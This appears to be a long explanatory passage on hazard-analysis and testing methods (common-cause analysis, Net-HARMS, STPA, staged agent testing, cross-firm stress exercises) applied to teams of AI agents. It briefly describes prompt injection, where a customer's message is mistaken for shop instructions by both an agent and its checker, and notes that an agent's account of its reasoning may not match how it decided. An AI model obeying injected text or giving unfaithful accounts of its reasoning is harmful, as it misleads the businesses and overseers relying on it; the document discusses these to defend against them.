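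FRAM links activities regardless of who performs them, so it does not require a hierarchy. An analyst could connect a shop's refund agent to a customer's agent without deciding which one is in charge. But the analyst would need to know how each agent's work varies, and either company might refuse to let an outsider observe it.

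## Techniques that map dependencies or test the assembled system

A shop that cannot observe another company's agent can still trace what its own agent depends on, and it can test several agents together to see how they affect each other. Aircraft engineers, human factors researchers and central banks used techniques like these before companies had teams of AI agents to test.

### Common-cause analysis

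An aircraft with three hydraulic systems should keep flying if one of them fails. The chance of losing all three is tiny if they fail independently, but if their pipes run side by side, fragments from one burst engine could cut all three.

Common-cause analysis checks that assumption. It belongs to the safety assessment process in SAE's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), which manufacturers can use to show that they meet certification rules. Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*, a guide from an engineering software company, divides it into three analyses. The right-hand column adapts them to a refund agent built on a hosted model, which runs on its developer's computers and which the shop reaches over the internet:

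| Analysis | Question about an aircraft | Question about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Zonal safety analysis | Which parts share a compartment, where one could damage another? | Which parts share a cloud region, an account or a block of text? |
| Particular risks analysis | Which outside events, such as fire or lightning, could affect several systems? | Could an outage, a model update or a sale day affect several safeguards? |
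| Common mode analysis | Do backup parts share a design, software or maintenance? | Do the checks share a base model, a policy record or an author? |

A language model reads the shop's instructions and the customer's message together as one block of text, so a customer can write a sentence that the model mistakes for an instruction from the shop. If a second model checks the refund by reading the same text, the same sentence may mislead it too.

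A diagram of the product would probably show the agent and the checker as two separate boxes. Aircraft engineers have the same difficulty with diagrams. Johansson, Tengroth and Hjelmstedt (2014) explain in *On the Use of Qualitative Methods for Common Cause Analysis* that most safety analyses start from system schematics, which don't adequately show where the hardware is physically located.

The shop can start with its fault trees and look for anything that could cause both events at each AND gate. Its tree for overpayment gave a rate of one double payment in 100,000 refunds, which assumes that missing confirmations (one in 1,000) and lagging records (one in 100) are independent.

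Now suppose that sale days account for only 2% of refunds, but for half of the missing confirmations and half of the lags. On those days, a confirmation goes missing 2.5% of the time and the records lag 25% of the time. Both happen for 0.025 × 0.25 = 0.625% of sale-day refunds, which raises the overall rate to about one in 7,800, nearly 13 times the original estimate, although neither average has changed. The beta-factor model would allow for this with a single fraction, whereas common-cause analysis identifies the sale day as the shared cause, so the shop could, for example, make the agent wait longer on busy days before it asks for a payment again.

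Kazula's *Common cause analysis of the air supply system* describes how all three analyses were used at the German Aerospace Center on the air supply of an electric aircraft engine powered by hydrogen fuel cells. The engine was an example design, so engineers could still change it cheaply in response to the analysis. Lanzani, Uliano and Scattolini (2024) built common mode analysis into software that generates fault trees automatically, which would make the analysis easier to repeat after each change. SAE notes that its processes may suit many applications besides aircraft.

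An aircraft manufacturer has drawings that show where every pipe runs, but a shop often knows little more about its suppliers than their names. Redshift's customers, for example, could have carefully mapped their zones before the Amazon outage without learning that they depended on Northern Virginia.

Common mode analysis can also miss a blind spot that two developers' models share, because outsiders cannot compare the developers' training data. None of the three analyses would have prompted anyone to ask about the broken lamp.

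### Breaking links and combining failures

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines and with each other, use Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) to map dependencies by recording who passes what information to whom. In the "broken links" version, the analyst removes one communication at a time and asks what could go wrong.

Stanton and Harvey, in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*, tried this on a Royal Navy training exercise in which Hawk jets fly low towards ships to imitate missiles. Their procedure had four steps:

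1. Draw a network of the people, machines and organisations involved, and another of their tasks.
2. Draw a network of the information they use, and combine all three to show who uses which information in which task.
3. Break each link between agents or between tasks, and list the information that would no longer arrive.
4. For each missing item, write down the resulting risk and a way to reduce it.

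The exercise had seven agents connected by 19 links and ten tasks connected by 12. The researchers identified 137 risks by breaking these 31 links. One risk was that pilots would not report near misses to the "duty holder", the person accountable for the risk to life. The researchers' expert adviser confirmed that pilots differ in what they count as a near miss.

After a Hawk jet struck the sea in 2000, the Navy raised the minimum height for flights that imitate missile attacks on ships. It raised the height again when less experienced pilots joined. Higher flights are safer for the pilots but look less like a missile skimming the waves, so the ship's crew gets less realistic training. The changes moved some of the risk from the jet to the ship, which a hazard list for the jet alone would not have shown.

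This discovery probably didn't come from breaking links. Stanton and Harvey mention the loss of realism in their history of the case, before they break any links, and that history came mainly from interviews with the same expert. The altitude problem also arises when pilots receive the new minimum height and obey it, so it isn't really a lost message. The method did give the problem a row next to the risks to the pilots, where someone deciding on the height could compare them.

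Stanton and Harvey broke one link at a time and left combinations for later research. Dallat, Salmon and Goode designed another method, Net-HARMS (the networked hazard analysis and risk management system), to find new risks that appear when existing ones interact. They developed it through work on led outdoor activities in Australia. According to the Outdoor Council's *Clare Dallat final thesis presentation*, risk assessments in that field had focused on frontline staff and rarely considered the wider system.

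A small version of the shop's refund work shows how the two methods differ. It has five tasks: the manager updates the policy, the agent checks the claim, the refund tool pays, the software records the payment, and the accountant audits a sample. The manager has just shortened the refund window from 60 days to 14. Breaking the links one at a time gives six rows:

| Broken link | Missing information | Result |
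|---|---|---|
| Policy update to claim check | The new window | The agent approves late refunds |
| Claim check to payment | The restocking fee | The tool pays too much |
| Payment to record | The confirmation | The order still looks unpaid |
| Record to claim check | An earlier refund | The agent approves a second one |
| Record to audit | The list of payments | The accountant has nothing to check |
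| Policy update to audit | The new window | The accountant applies the old one |

If only the link in the bottom row breaks, no harm follows as long as the agent keeps to 14 days, because every refund then also satisfies the 60-day rule. The audit should catch late refunds if only the link in the top row breaks. But if both links break, the agent approves late refunds and the accountant accepts them, so the loss continues until somebody notices by chance. Both links could break because the manager forgets to send one announcement.

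An analyst who breaks one link at a time records these two rows without connecting them. With Net-HARMS, the analyst asks what happens when a failure in one task meets a failure in another, which leads directly to the combination. The shop could examine every pair in an afternoon because six links make only 15 pairs, whereas the 31 links in the Hawk exercise make 465 pairs.

Dallat and colleagues compared the risks that Net-HARMS predicted in a case study with real accident records, and report that the method could identify almost all the risks that featured in the accidents. This suggests that the method misses few risks. However, the comparison doesn't show how many of the predicted combinations were realistic, and a long enough list of risks will match most accidents.

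Breaking links does not reveal harm from messages that arrive correctly, such as the prices that the two booksellers' programs read from each other. It also misses the lamp case, because the shop's replacement system and refund agent have no link to break. An analyst could cover that case by listing the links that do not exist. The shop's five tasks allow 5 × 4 = 20 one-way links, of which 14 are missing. For each missing link, the analyst would ask whether the receiving task needs information from the sending task.

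In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024) used broken links and a related method to examine an uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broad human-level abilities. They found five categories of risk. Existing defence design processes seemed able to manage most of the problems with sub-optimal performance. Two categories, risks from misaligned goals and from superintelligence, were new to conventional safety management. Since no such aircraft exists, nobody can compare these predictions with accidents, as Dallat and colleagues did with theirs. A study of a working team of refund or coding agents would test the methods more fairly.

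### Staged testing of agent groups

All the methods so far require an analyst to imagine the outcome, whereas a test of several agents together can produce one that nobody imagined. Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing for an organisation that controls all its agents, with more exposure to real consequences at each:

1. Simulation: the agents work on simplified problems in an artificial environment.
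2. Sandbox: the agents face realistic conditions but remain fully isolated from the real world.
3. Pilot: the organisation uses them for real work on a small scale, with additional safeguards and human oversight.
4. Full deployment: the organisation monitors known failure modes and gives people ways to report new ones.

If the results of one stage contradict those of the stage before, the organisation should find out why before it continues.

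Alexander and Kelly's simulations used simplified models of vehicles. In simulations of AI agents, only the environment is artificial, and the agents should have the same models, instructions and tools that they will have in use. Even a small change in a prompt's wording can alter how a group behaves, so Reid and colleagues treat an agent with a new prompt as effectively a different agent. Groups also behave differently from one run to the next, so testers have to repeat each simulation many times.

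Repeating a simulation many times may not be enough to reveal a failure. The shop's two lamp agents, which kept ordering and discounting 200 lamps a week after one wrong delivery, would show no fault in a simulation of 1,000 ordinary weeks, because the loop appears only if the tester delivers too many lamps. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which the tester deliberately causes problems, for example by cutting off a tool, giving agents contradictory goals or adding a faulty agent.

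The tester also needs a baseline, such as a single agent doing the same work, a human team, or the group's own performance at launch. Running each lamp agent alone, for instance, would show that the loss comes from the combination.

Most of the data from such tests is text, including messages between agents and records of their reasoning. People read it more reliably than software does but far more slowly. Testers can use another language model to read it if they first compare its judgements with those of people, and repeat the comparison whenever the system changes significantly. An agent's account of its own reasoning is weaker evidence than a log of its actions, because the account may be plausible without matching how the model reached its decision.

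The main idea behind the toolkit is validity, which Reid and colleagues take from research on educational tests and AI evaluation. A test is valid if there is good evidence that it measures what the tester intends and supports the decision that the tester wants to make. The same test can be valid for one decision and not for another. They distinguish five types, here with examples from the shop:

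| Type of validity | Question | How the shop's test could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | No simulated customer asks for both a replacement and a refund |
| Criterion | Do the scores match a trusted standard or real outcome? | Agents with high scores get as many complaints as the others |
| Construct | Does the test measure the thing that matters? | It counts messages of agreement, but the agents may agree on a mistake |
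| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | Real customers are less patient than simulated ones |
| Consequential | What happens if people rely on a wrong result? | The shop stops reviewing large refunds, which the test never included |

Reid and colleagues suggest using a safety factor to allow for weak external validity. The tester multiplies the failure rate in simulation by this factor to estimate the rate in real use, choosing a larger factor when the simulation is less trustworthy. For example, a simulated failure rate of 1% and a factor of five would give an estimate of 5%.

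This rule doesn't work when the simulation shows no failures, because multiplying zero by five gives zero. A group that fails in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 runs without a failure. After 300 clean runs, a cautious tester would therefore apply the factor to 1% rather than zero. Choosing n also takes judgement, since the toolkit gives no formula for it.

Anthropic's experiments with hiring panels and rival translators are examples of this kind of test, although they did not use the toolkit.

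The later stages also have weaknesses. The Hugging Face incident gives testers good reason to check the sandbox as well as the agents inside it. A pilot can also be too small or too well staffed to reveal a problem. In the invented example of Waymo's queue, a pilot with a tenth of the cars and the same assistants would have produced about 2.5 requests a minute and no backlog. Similarly, Reid and colleagues say that extra human oversight in a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear when the extra people leave.

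### Exercises across organisations

The toolkit depends on one organisation being able to put all the agents in the same test. If the systems belong to different companies, a public body can give every company the same scenario, combine their responses and tell them the result.

The Bank of England (2024) ran a market-shock exercise using a hypothetical scenario in which geopolitical tensions cause a shock lasting ten business days and a medium-sized hedge fund defaults. Participating firms received a day-by-day story and price movements for about 40 market variables. For instance, the yield on British government bonds rose by 1.15 percentage points.

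In the first round, the firms worked out how the shock would affect them and what they would do. Firms other than banks faced demands for about £94 billion in additional collateral. Many had counted on repo, short-term borrowing secured on bonds, but their plans for it conflicted with the banks' plans.

Several types of firm also planned to sell corporate bonds at the same time, while most potential buyers would have entered the market slowly. The Bank concluded that trading in this market could suddenly stall, with prices falling fast before sales could go through. Some of the selling came from pension schemes, which wanted to put more money into funds that were rebuilding their safety buffers. Rebuilding a buffer is sensible for a single fund, and a supervisor examining that fund alone would probably have approved.

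For the second round, the Bank discussed the mismatches with the firms and made the scenario worse to reflect their combined behaviour, with corporate bond prices falling further and borrowing becoming harder. The firms then said how their plans would change.

An AI version could work the same way. Suppose a model developer has an outage, and ten shops each plan to switch their refund agents to the same backup developer. Each shop needs 100 requests a minute, and the backup developer can handle only 400 more. Any one shop's plan would work on its own, but together they need 1,000. In the second round, the organiser tells the shops that the backup is overloaded, and six of them decide to send claims to human staff instead, which leaves enough capacity for the other four. But if those six shops all hire the same call centre, it may fail next, so the organiser would need a third round to find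 out.

Such an exercise would have one advantage over the Bank's, because a shop could run a copy of its agent on the scenario and report what the copy did. A financial firm has to predict what its traders would do, and people may behave differently in a panic. The shop's managers would still have to predict their own decisions.

The Bank of England calls its results hypothetical and not a forecast. The sample leans towards large firms, and the results depend on the firms' positions on 31 October 2023. Hedge funds were net lenders in the government bond repo market on that date but became large net borrowers during 2024, so one important starting condition had changed before the Bank published its report.

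The exercise took 17 months from launch to final report. An exercise for AI agents would have to be much faster to keep up with their updates. It would probably use automated runs for the agents and less frequent rounds for the managers.

### Matching the techniques to the scenarios

The table also includes STPA and FRAM. It is based on the questions each technique makes an analyst ask, not on a test of which one finds the most hazards.

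| Kind of scenario | Most suitable techniques | How the analyst could still miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Compound and cascading | Net-HARMS for failures in different tasks; system-wide exercises for overloads that spread between organisations | The analyst breaks links only one at a time, or the exercise leaves out an organisation |
| Shared dependency | Common-cause analysis; system-wide exercises for backups that many companies plan to use | Suppliers do not reveal their own suppliers, or different models share a blind spot |
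| Feedback loop | STPA for missing feedback between controllers; simulation with a deliberate disturbance | The route back to the input runs through another company |
| Slow accumulation | FRAM for safeguards that weaken together; monitoring against performance at launch | The organisation compares each month only with the last |
| Interaction between AI systems | Simulation and adversarial testing if one organisation controls the agents; system-wide exercises if several do | The agents change after the test, or one owner refuses to take part |

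## Whether systems-level techniques find more

A shop that tried STPA, FRAM and Net-HARMS on its refund agent would almost certainly list more hazards than it would with FMEA. The longer list alone would prove little, because an analyst can lengthen any list by splitting one hazard into several or adding events that will never happen.

### What would count as evidence

Researchers usually score an analyst's list of risks against a benchmark list that experts have drawn up for the same system. A risk on both lists is a hit, a benchmark risk that the analyst leaves out is a miss, and a risk that only the analyst lists is a false alarm. A common summary score, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guesswork.

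Suppose there are 100 candidate risks, of which the experts accept 40:

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 30 | 70 |
| Hits | 24 | 34 |
| Misses | 16 | 6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 36 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Analyst B finds more of the accepted risks but gets half the score. A safety team might still prefer B, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to review, whereas a missed hazard gets no safeguard.

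A more serious problem is that nobody has a full list of the hazards of any real system. The experts' list has gaps too, so an analyst who notices a hazard they missed loses marks for it. Dallat, Salmon and Goode, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, scored participants against an expert analysis that Dallat and Salmon had developed. Subject experts then examined the participants' false alarms and found that these might be credible risks.

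Later accidents are a better benchmark because nobody can dispute that they were possible. Ideally, two teams would analyze the same system for the same number of hours using different methods, seal their hazard lists, and compare them with what went wrong over the following years. But this test would be slow and serious accidents are rare, so researchers mostly compare hazard lists with each other.

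### Comparisons on the same system

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) studied a car system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher analysed it with STPA. A second, who had not reviewed those results, then analysed the same documents with FMEA. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, in roughly the same time. Both methods found 13 of the hazards, while STPA alone found nine and FMEA alone found eight.

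These counts depend on how finely each analyst divided the hazards. The paper matches 13 FMEA rows to 11 STPA hazards, because two of those hazards each cover two rows. That leaves 11 hazards, not nine, that only STPA found.

The results give some support to the claim that STPA is better at finding interactions. Going by the paper's percentages, STPA found all five of the hazards that involved interactions between components, and FMEA found three. STPA also gave more detailed causes, such as delayed signals. But FMEA found eight hazards that STPA missed, most of them component failures, and ranked its findings by risk. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods complemented each other.

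The analysts also differed in experience. The one who used FMEA had 20 years in industry, and the one who used STPA had five years in research. With only one person per method, it is impossible to tell whether a hazard was missed because of the method or the analyst.

Some earlier studies were much more favourable to STPA. In one, researchers examined a new procedure for changing altitude over oceans and found 19 safety requirements that were missing from two official analyses. However, Sulaman and colleagues point out that people who had helped develop STPA carried out such comparisons.

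Two later studies compared systems-level methods with each other. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (2022), Hulme, Stanton and colleagues tested STPA, Net-HARMS and the broken-links version of EAST for reliability (whether the same analyst gets the same result twice) and validity (whether the result matches a benchmark). STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant differences between them.

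In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023) added FRAM to the same three methods and had four analysts apply them to a hypothetical workplace, again with only one analyst per method. STPA had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest false alarm rate and the highest Matthews coefficient. This result is still more credible than the early praise for STPA, because Salmon, who worked on the study, had helped design Net-HARMS, one of the methods that did worse.

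Neither study included FMEA or fault trees, so neither can show that the newer methods find more than the older ones. STPA has the best record of the systems-level methods, but the evidence supports using it alongside FMEA, not instead of it. These comparisons also predate today's AI agents, so they provide little evidence of how well any of the methods would work on agents from several companies.

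### Disagreement between analysts

The results may depend as much on the analyst as on the method. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) reports a study in which 30 safety professionals analysed the 2018 collision in Arizona in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian. They used three methods and repeated the work four weeks later. The researchers supplied the contributory factors, so the analysts only had to classify and connect them. Even so, agreement was weak to moderate, both between analysts and between each analyst's two attempts.

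The accident-analysis counterpart of STPA produced significantly more agreement between analysts than the other two methods. The participants had only brief training and an hour for each analysis, so experienced users might agree more. But identifying hazards in advance is probably harder, because the analyst has to think of the entries as well as arrange them.

The same paper describes a 2022 healthcare study in which teams also disagreed. Three teams analysed the same case with the same method and drew 15, 31 and 21 causal links. Carlucci and colleagues consider such variation normal for qualitative methods, which they say are meant to let others check an analyst's judgements, not to remove them. Salmon acknowledges in *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* that his field lacks evidence for the reliability and validity of its systems methods.

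When analysts disagree, a company that relies on one of them can miss hazards that the others would find, so combining their lists can help. In the Net-HARMS study, Dallat and colleagues found that individual analysts performed poorly, but that pooling their analyses significantly improved validity. If five analysts each notice an independent random 40% of the hazards, together they notice 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Pooling also combines their false alarms, so someone has to review a longer list.

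### Estimating what both teams missed

Analysts can also use the overlap between two separate lists to estimate how many hazards are on neither. Biologists use the same technique, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one team lists 40 hazards and another lists 30, with 20 in common. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40, or half. If it also found half of all the hazards there are, its 30 must be half of the total:

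N ≈ 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The lists contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so about 10 are on neither.

This calculation assumes that the hazards the first team found are no easier for the second team to find than any others. Suppose instead that both teams work for the shop and neither thinks about customers' own agents, which create another 30 hazards. The lists do not change, so the estimate is still 60, but the true total is now 90 and the teams have missed 40 hazards instead of 10.

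The estimate can be badly wrong even without a complete blind spot. Suppose a system has 20 obvious hazards and 80 obscure ones, and each of two teams independently notices 90% of the obvious hazards and 15% of the obscure ones. Each team lists 18 + 12 = 30 hazards, and on average 16.2 + 1.8 = 18 appear on both lists. The estimate is therefore 30 × 30 / 18 = 50, half the true number. The estimate can also be too high if the teams deliberately search in different places, because their lists then overlap less.

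For the collision avoidance system, the paper's counts give an estimate of 22 × 21 / 13, or about 36 hazards. The two analysts found 30 between them, so about six would be missing. More may well be missing, because neither analyst recorded any hazard from human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves little human input. But a driver who intervenes during automatic braking switches the system off for that emergency, so one who pressed the pedal too gently might lose needed braking.

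A high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but a low one is a poor reason to stop.

### Google's trial of STPA

Google could compare an analysis with real outages rather than with another list of hazards. Mylius describes a pilot study in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of Google's services. They identified defects and claimed that the analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if Google had done it at the start. If each engineer worked half-time, the study took five person-months, which seems like little effort for a company of Google's size.

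The people who judged this result had a stake in it. Mylius credits the account to Tim Falzone and John Thomas. Falzone, of Google, co-wrote *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024), an article on how the company keeps its services running. Thomas, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-wrote the STPA handbook and was still teaching the method with Google staff in March 2026, in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026).

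Their claim may be true, but it is about what would have happened, and a defect is much easier to connect with an outage after the outage. Mylius also does not mention a comparison with a second pair of engineers who spent the same five months on a conventional review.

Google began STPA training in 2021 with 40 staff and went on to develop its own course, which is some evidence that its engineers found the method useful. The company says STPA has revealed unknown problems in time to prevent outages. Klein, in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, says that his team at Google Maps has prevented major incidents by using it during design. But the engineers might have found the same problems with any method that gave them time to study how services interact. Google could test this by analysing half of a group of similar services with STPA, giving the other half the same hours of conventional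 review, and comparing the number of outages in each half.

### Whether language models widen the search

STPA can produce more entries than a small team can handle. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a system with only five components and 20 commands could have 80 unsafe commands (four per command) and 320 loss scenarios (four per unsafe command). At ten minutes each, the scenarios alone would take 53 hours.

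In one study, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, drafted 50 unsafe commands and 50 loss scenarios for an aircraft's brakes. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the commands and 49 scenarios correct and useful. Two earlier studies with older models found about half of the output or less correct.

The score for scenarios overstates how well the model did. The researchers' prompt included hazards from systems other than the aircraft brakes, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those hazards. The reviewers marked all 22 correct and useful, including one about a satellite that fails to collect scientific data. The brake example also comes from the STPA handbook, which the model may have seen in training.

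The study measured how many of the drafts were right, not how many hazards they left out. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but that would not show that they miss fewer hazards.

There is some evidence that language models can help analysts find links they would otherwise miss. GPT-4o suggested links between hazards and losses that were missing from the handbook, such as the link between exposing a non-patient to radiation and injuring that person. Mylius also argues that a step-by-step method lets language models do more of the analysis, which saves experts' time.

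A model could also narrow the search, because people who start with 50 plausible scenarios may spend the day correcting them instead of looking for others. Running the same model twice does not provide an independent check. If two runs each listed 40 hazards, with 38 in common, capture-recapture would estimate a total of about 42 and suggest that almost nothing was missing, even if both runs had missed the same hazards. It would be safer for people to write their own list before reading the model's.

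### Anticipation or resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky questioned how much effort should go into such searches. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he distinguished anticipation (predicting and preventing dangers) from resilience (coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them). Money spent on preventing one predicted danger does little good if a different one occurs, whereas spare capacity and general knowledge help with both. He accepted that anticipation makes sense where people can predict a danger well and know how to prevent it, but he favoured resilience for uncertain dangers.

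Resilience engineering, a field that Hollnagel and others developed in the 2000s, applies similar ideas to workplaces such as hospitals and control rooms. Its supporters want organisations to detect trouble early, keep enough slack to adjust, and recover quickly. They accept hazard lists as a way to anticipate trouble, but they also expect surprises that no list contains.

Suppose the shop faces ten scenarios that would each cost $5,000, and it can afford either more analysis or a daily limit on payouts. The analysis would let the shop identify and prevent half of them, saving $25,000. The limit would reduce every loss by 60%, foreseen or not, saving $30,000. Analysis is the better choice only if it catches more than six of the ten, and the shop has no reliable way to know whether it will.

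The main objection to relying on resilience is that people cannot recover from some harms. Once the agent has published customers' addresses, a payout limit cannot make them private again, and no recovery plan could have helped the 71 people who died over Überlingen. Learning from mistakes works only if the first mistake is survivable. People can also notice slowly accumulating harm too late, as they might in the scenario that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

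A follower of Wildavsky could reply that irreversible harms are not necessarily predictable. Spending more on prediction will not help if nobody can foresee how a harm would happen, and people can imagine an unlimited number of catastrophes. This is a strong objection to trying to list every route to disaster, but people can sometimes prevent a harm without knowing how it would happen. The shop, for example, can list "customers' addresses become public" as a loss and remove the agent's access to addresses it does not need.

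It therefore makes sense to rely mostly on anticipation where a loss would be permanent, and more on limits, slack and recovery elsewhere. But whether a loss looks permanent depends on where the system boundary is drawn. Waymo can recover a stranded robotaxi within hours, but if the same car delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the city has suffered a permanent loss. A hazard list drawn up for the car alone would wrongly class the stranding as recoverable.
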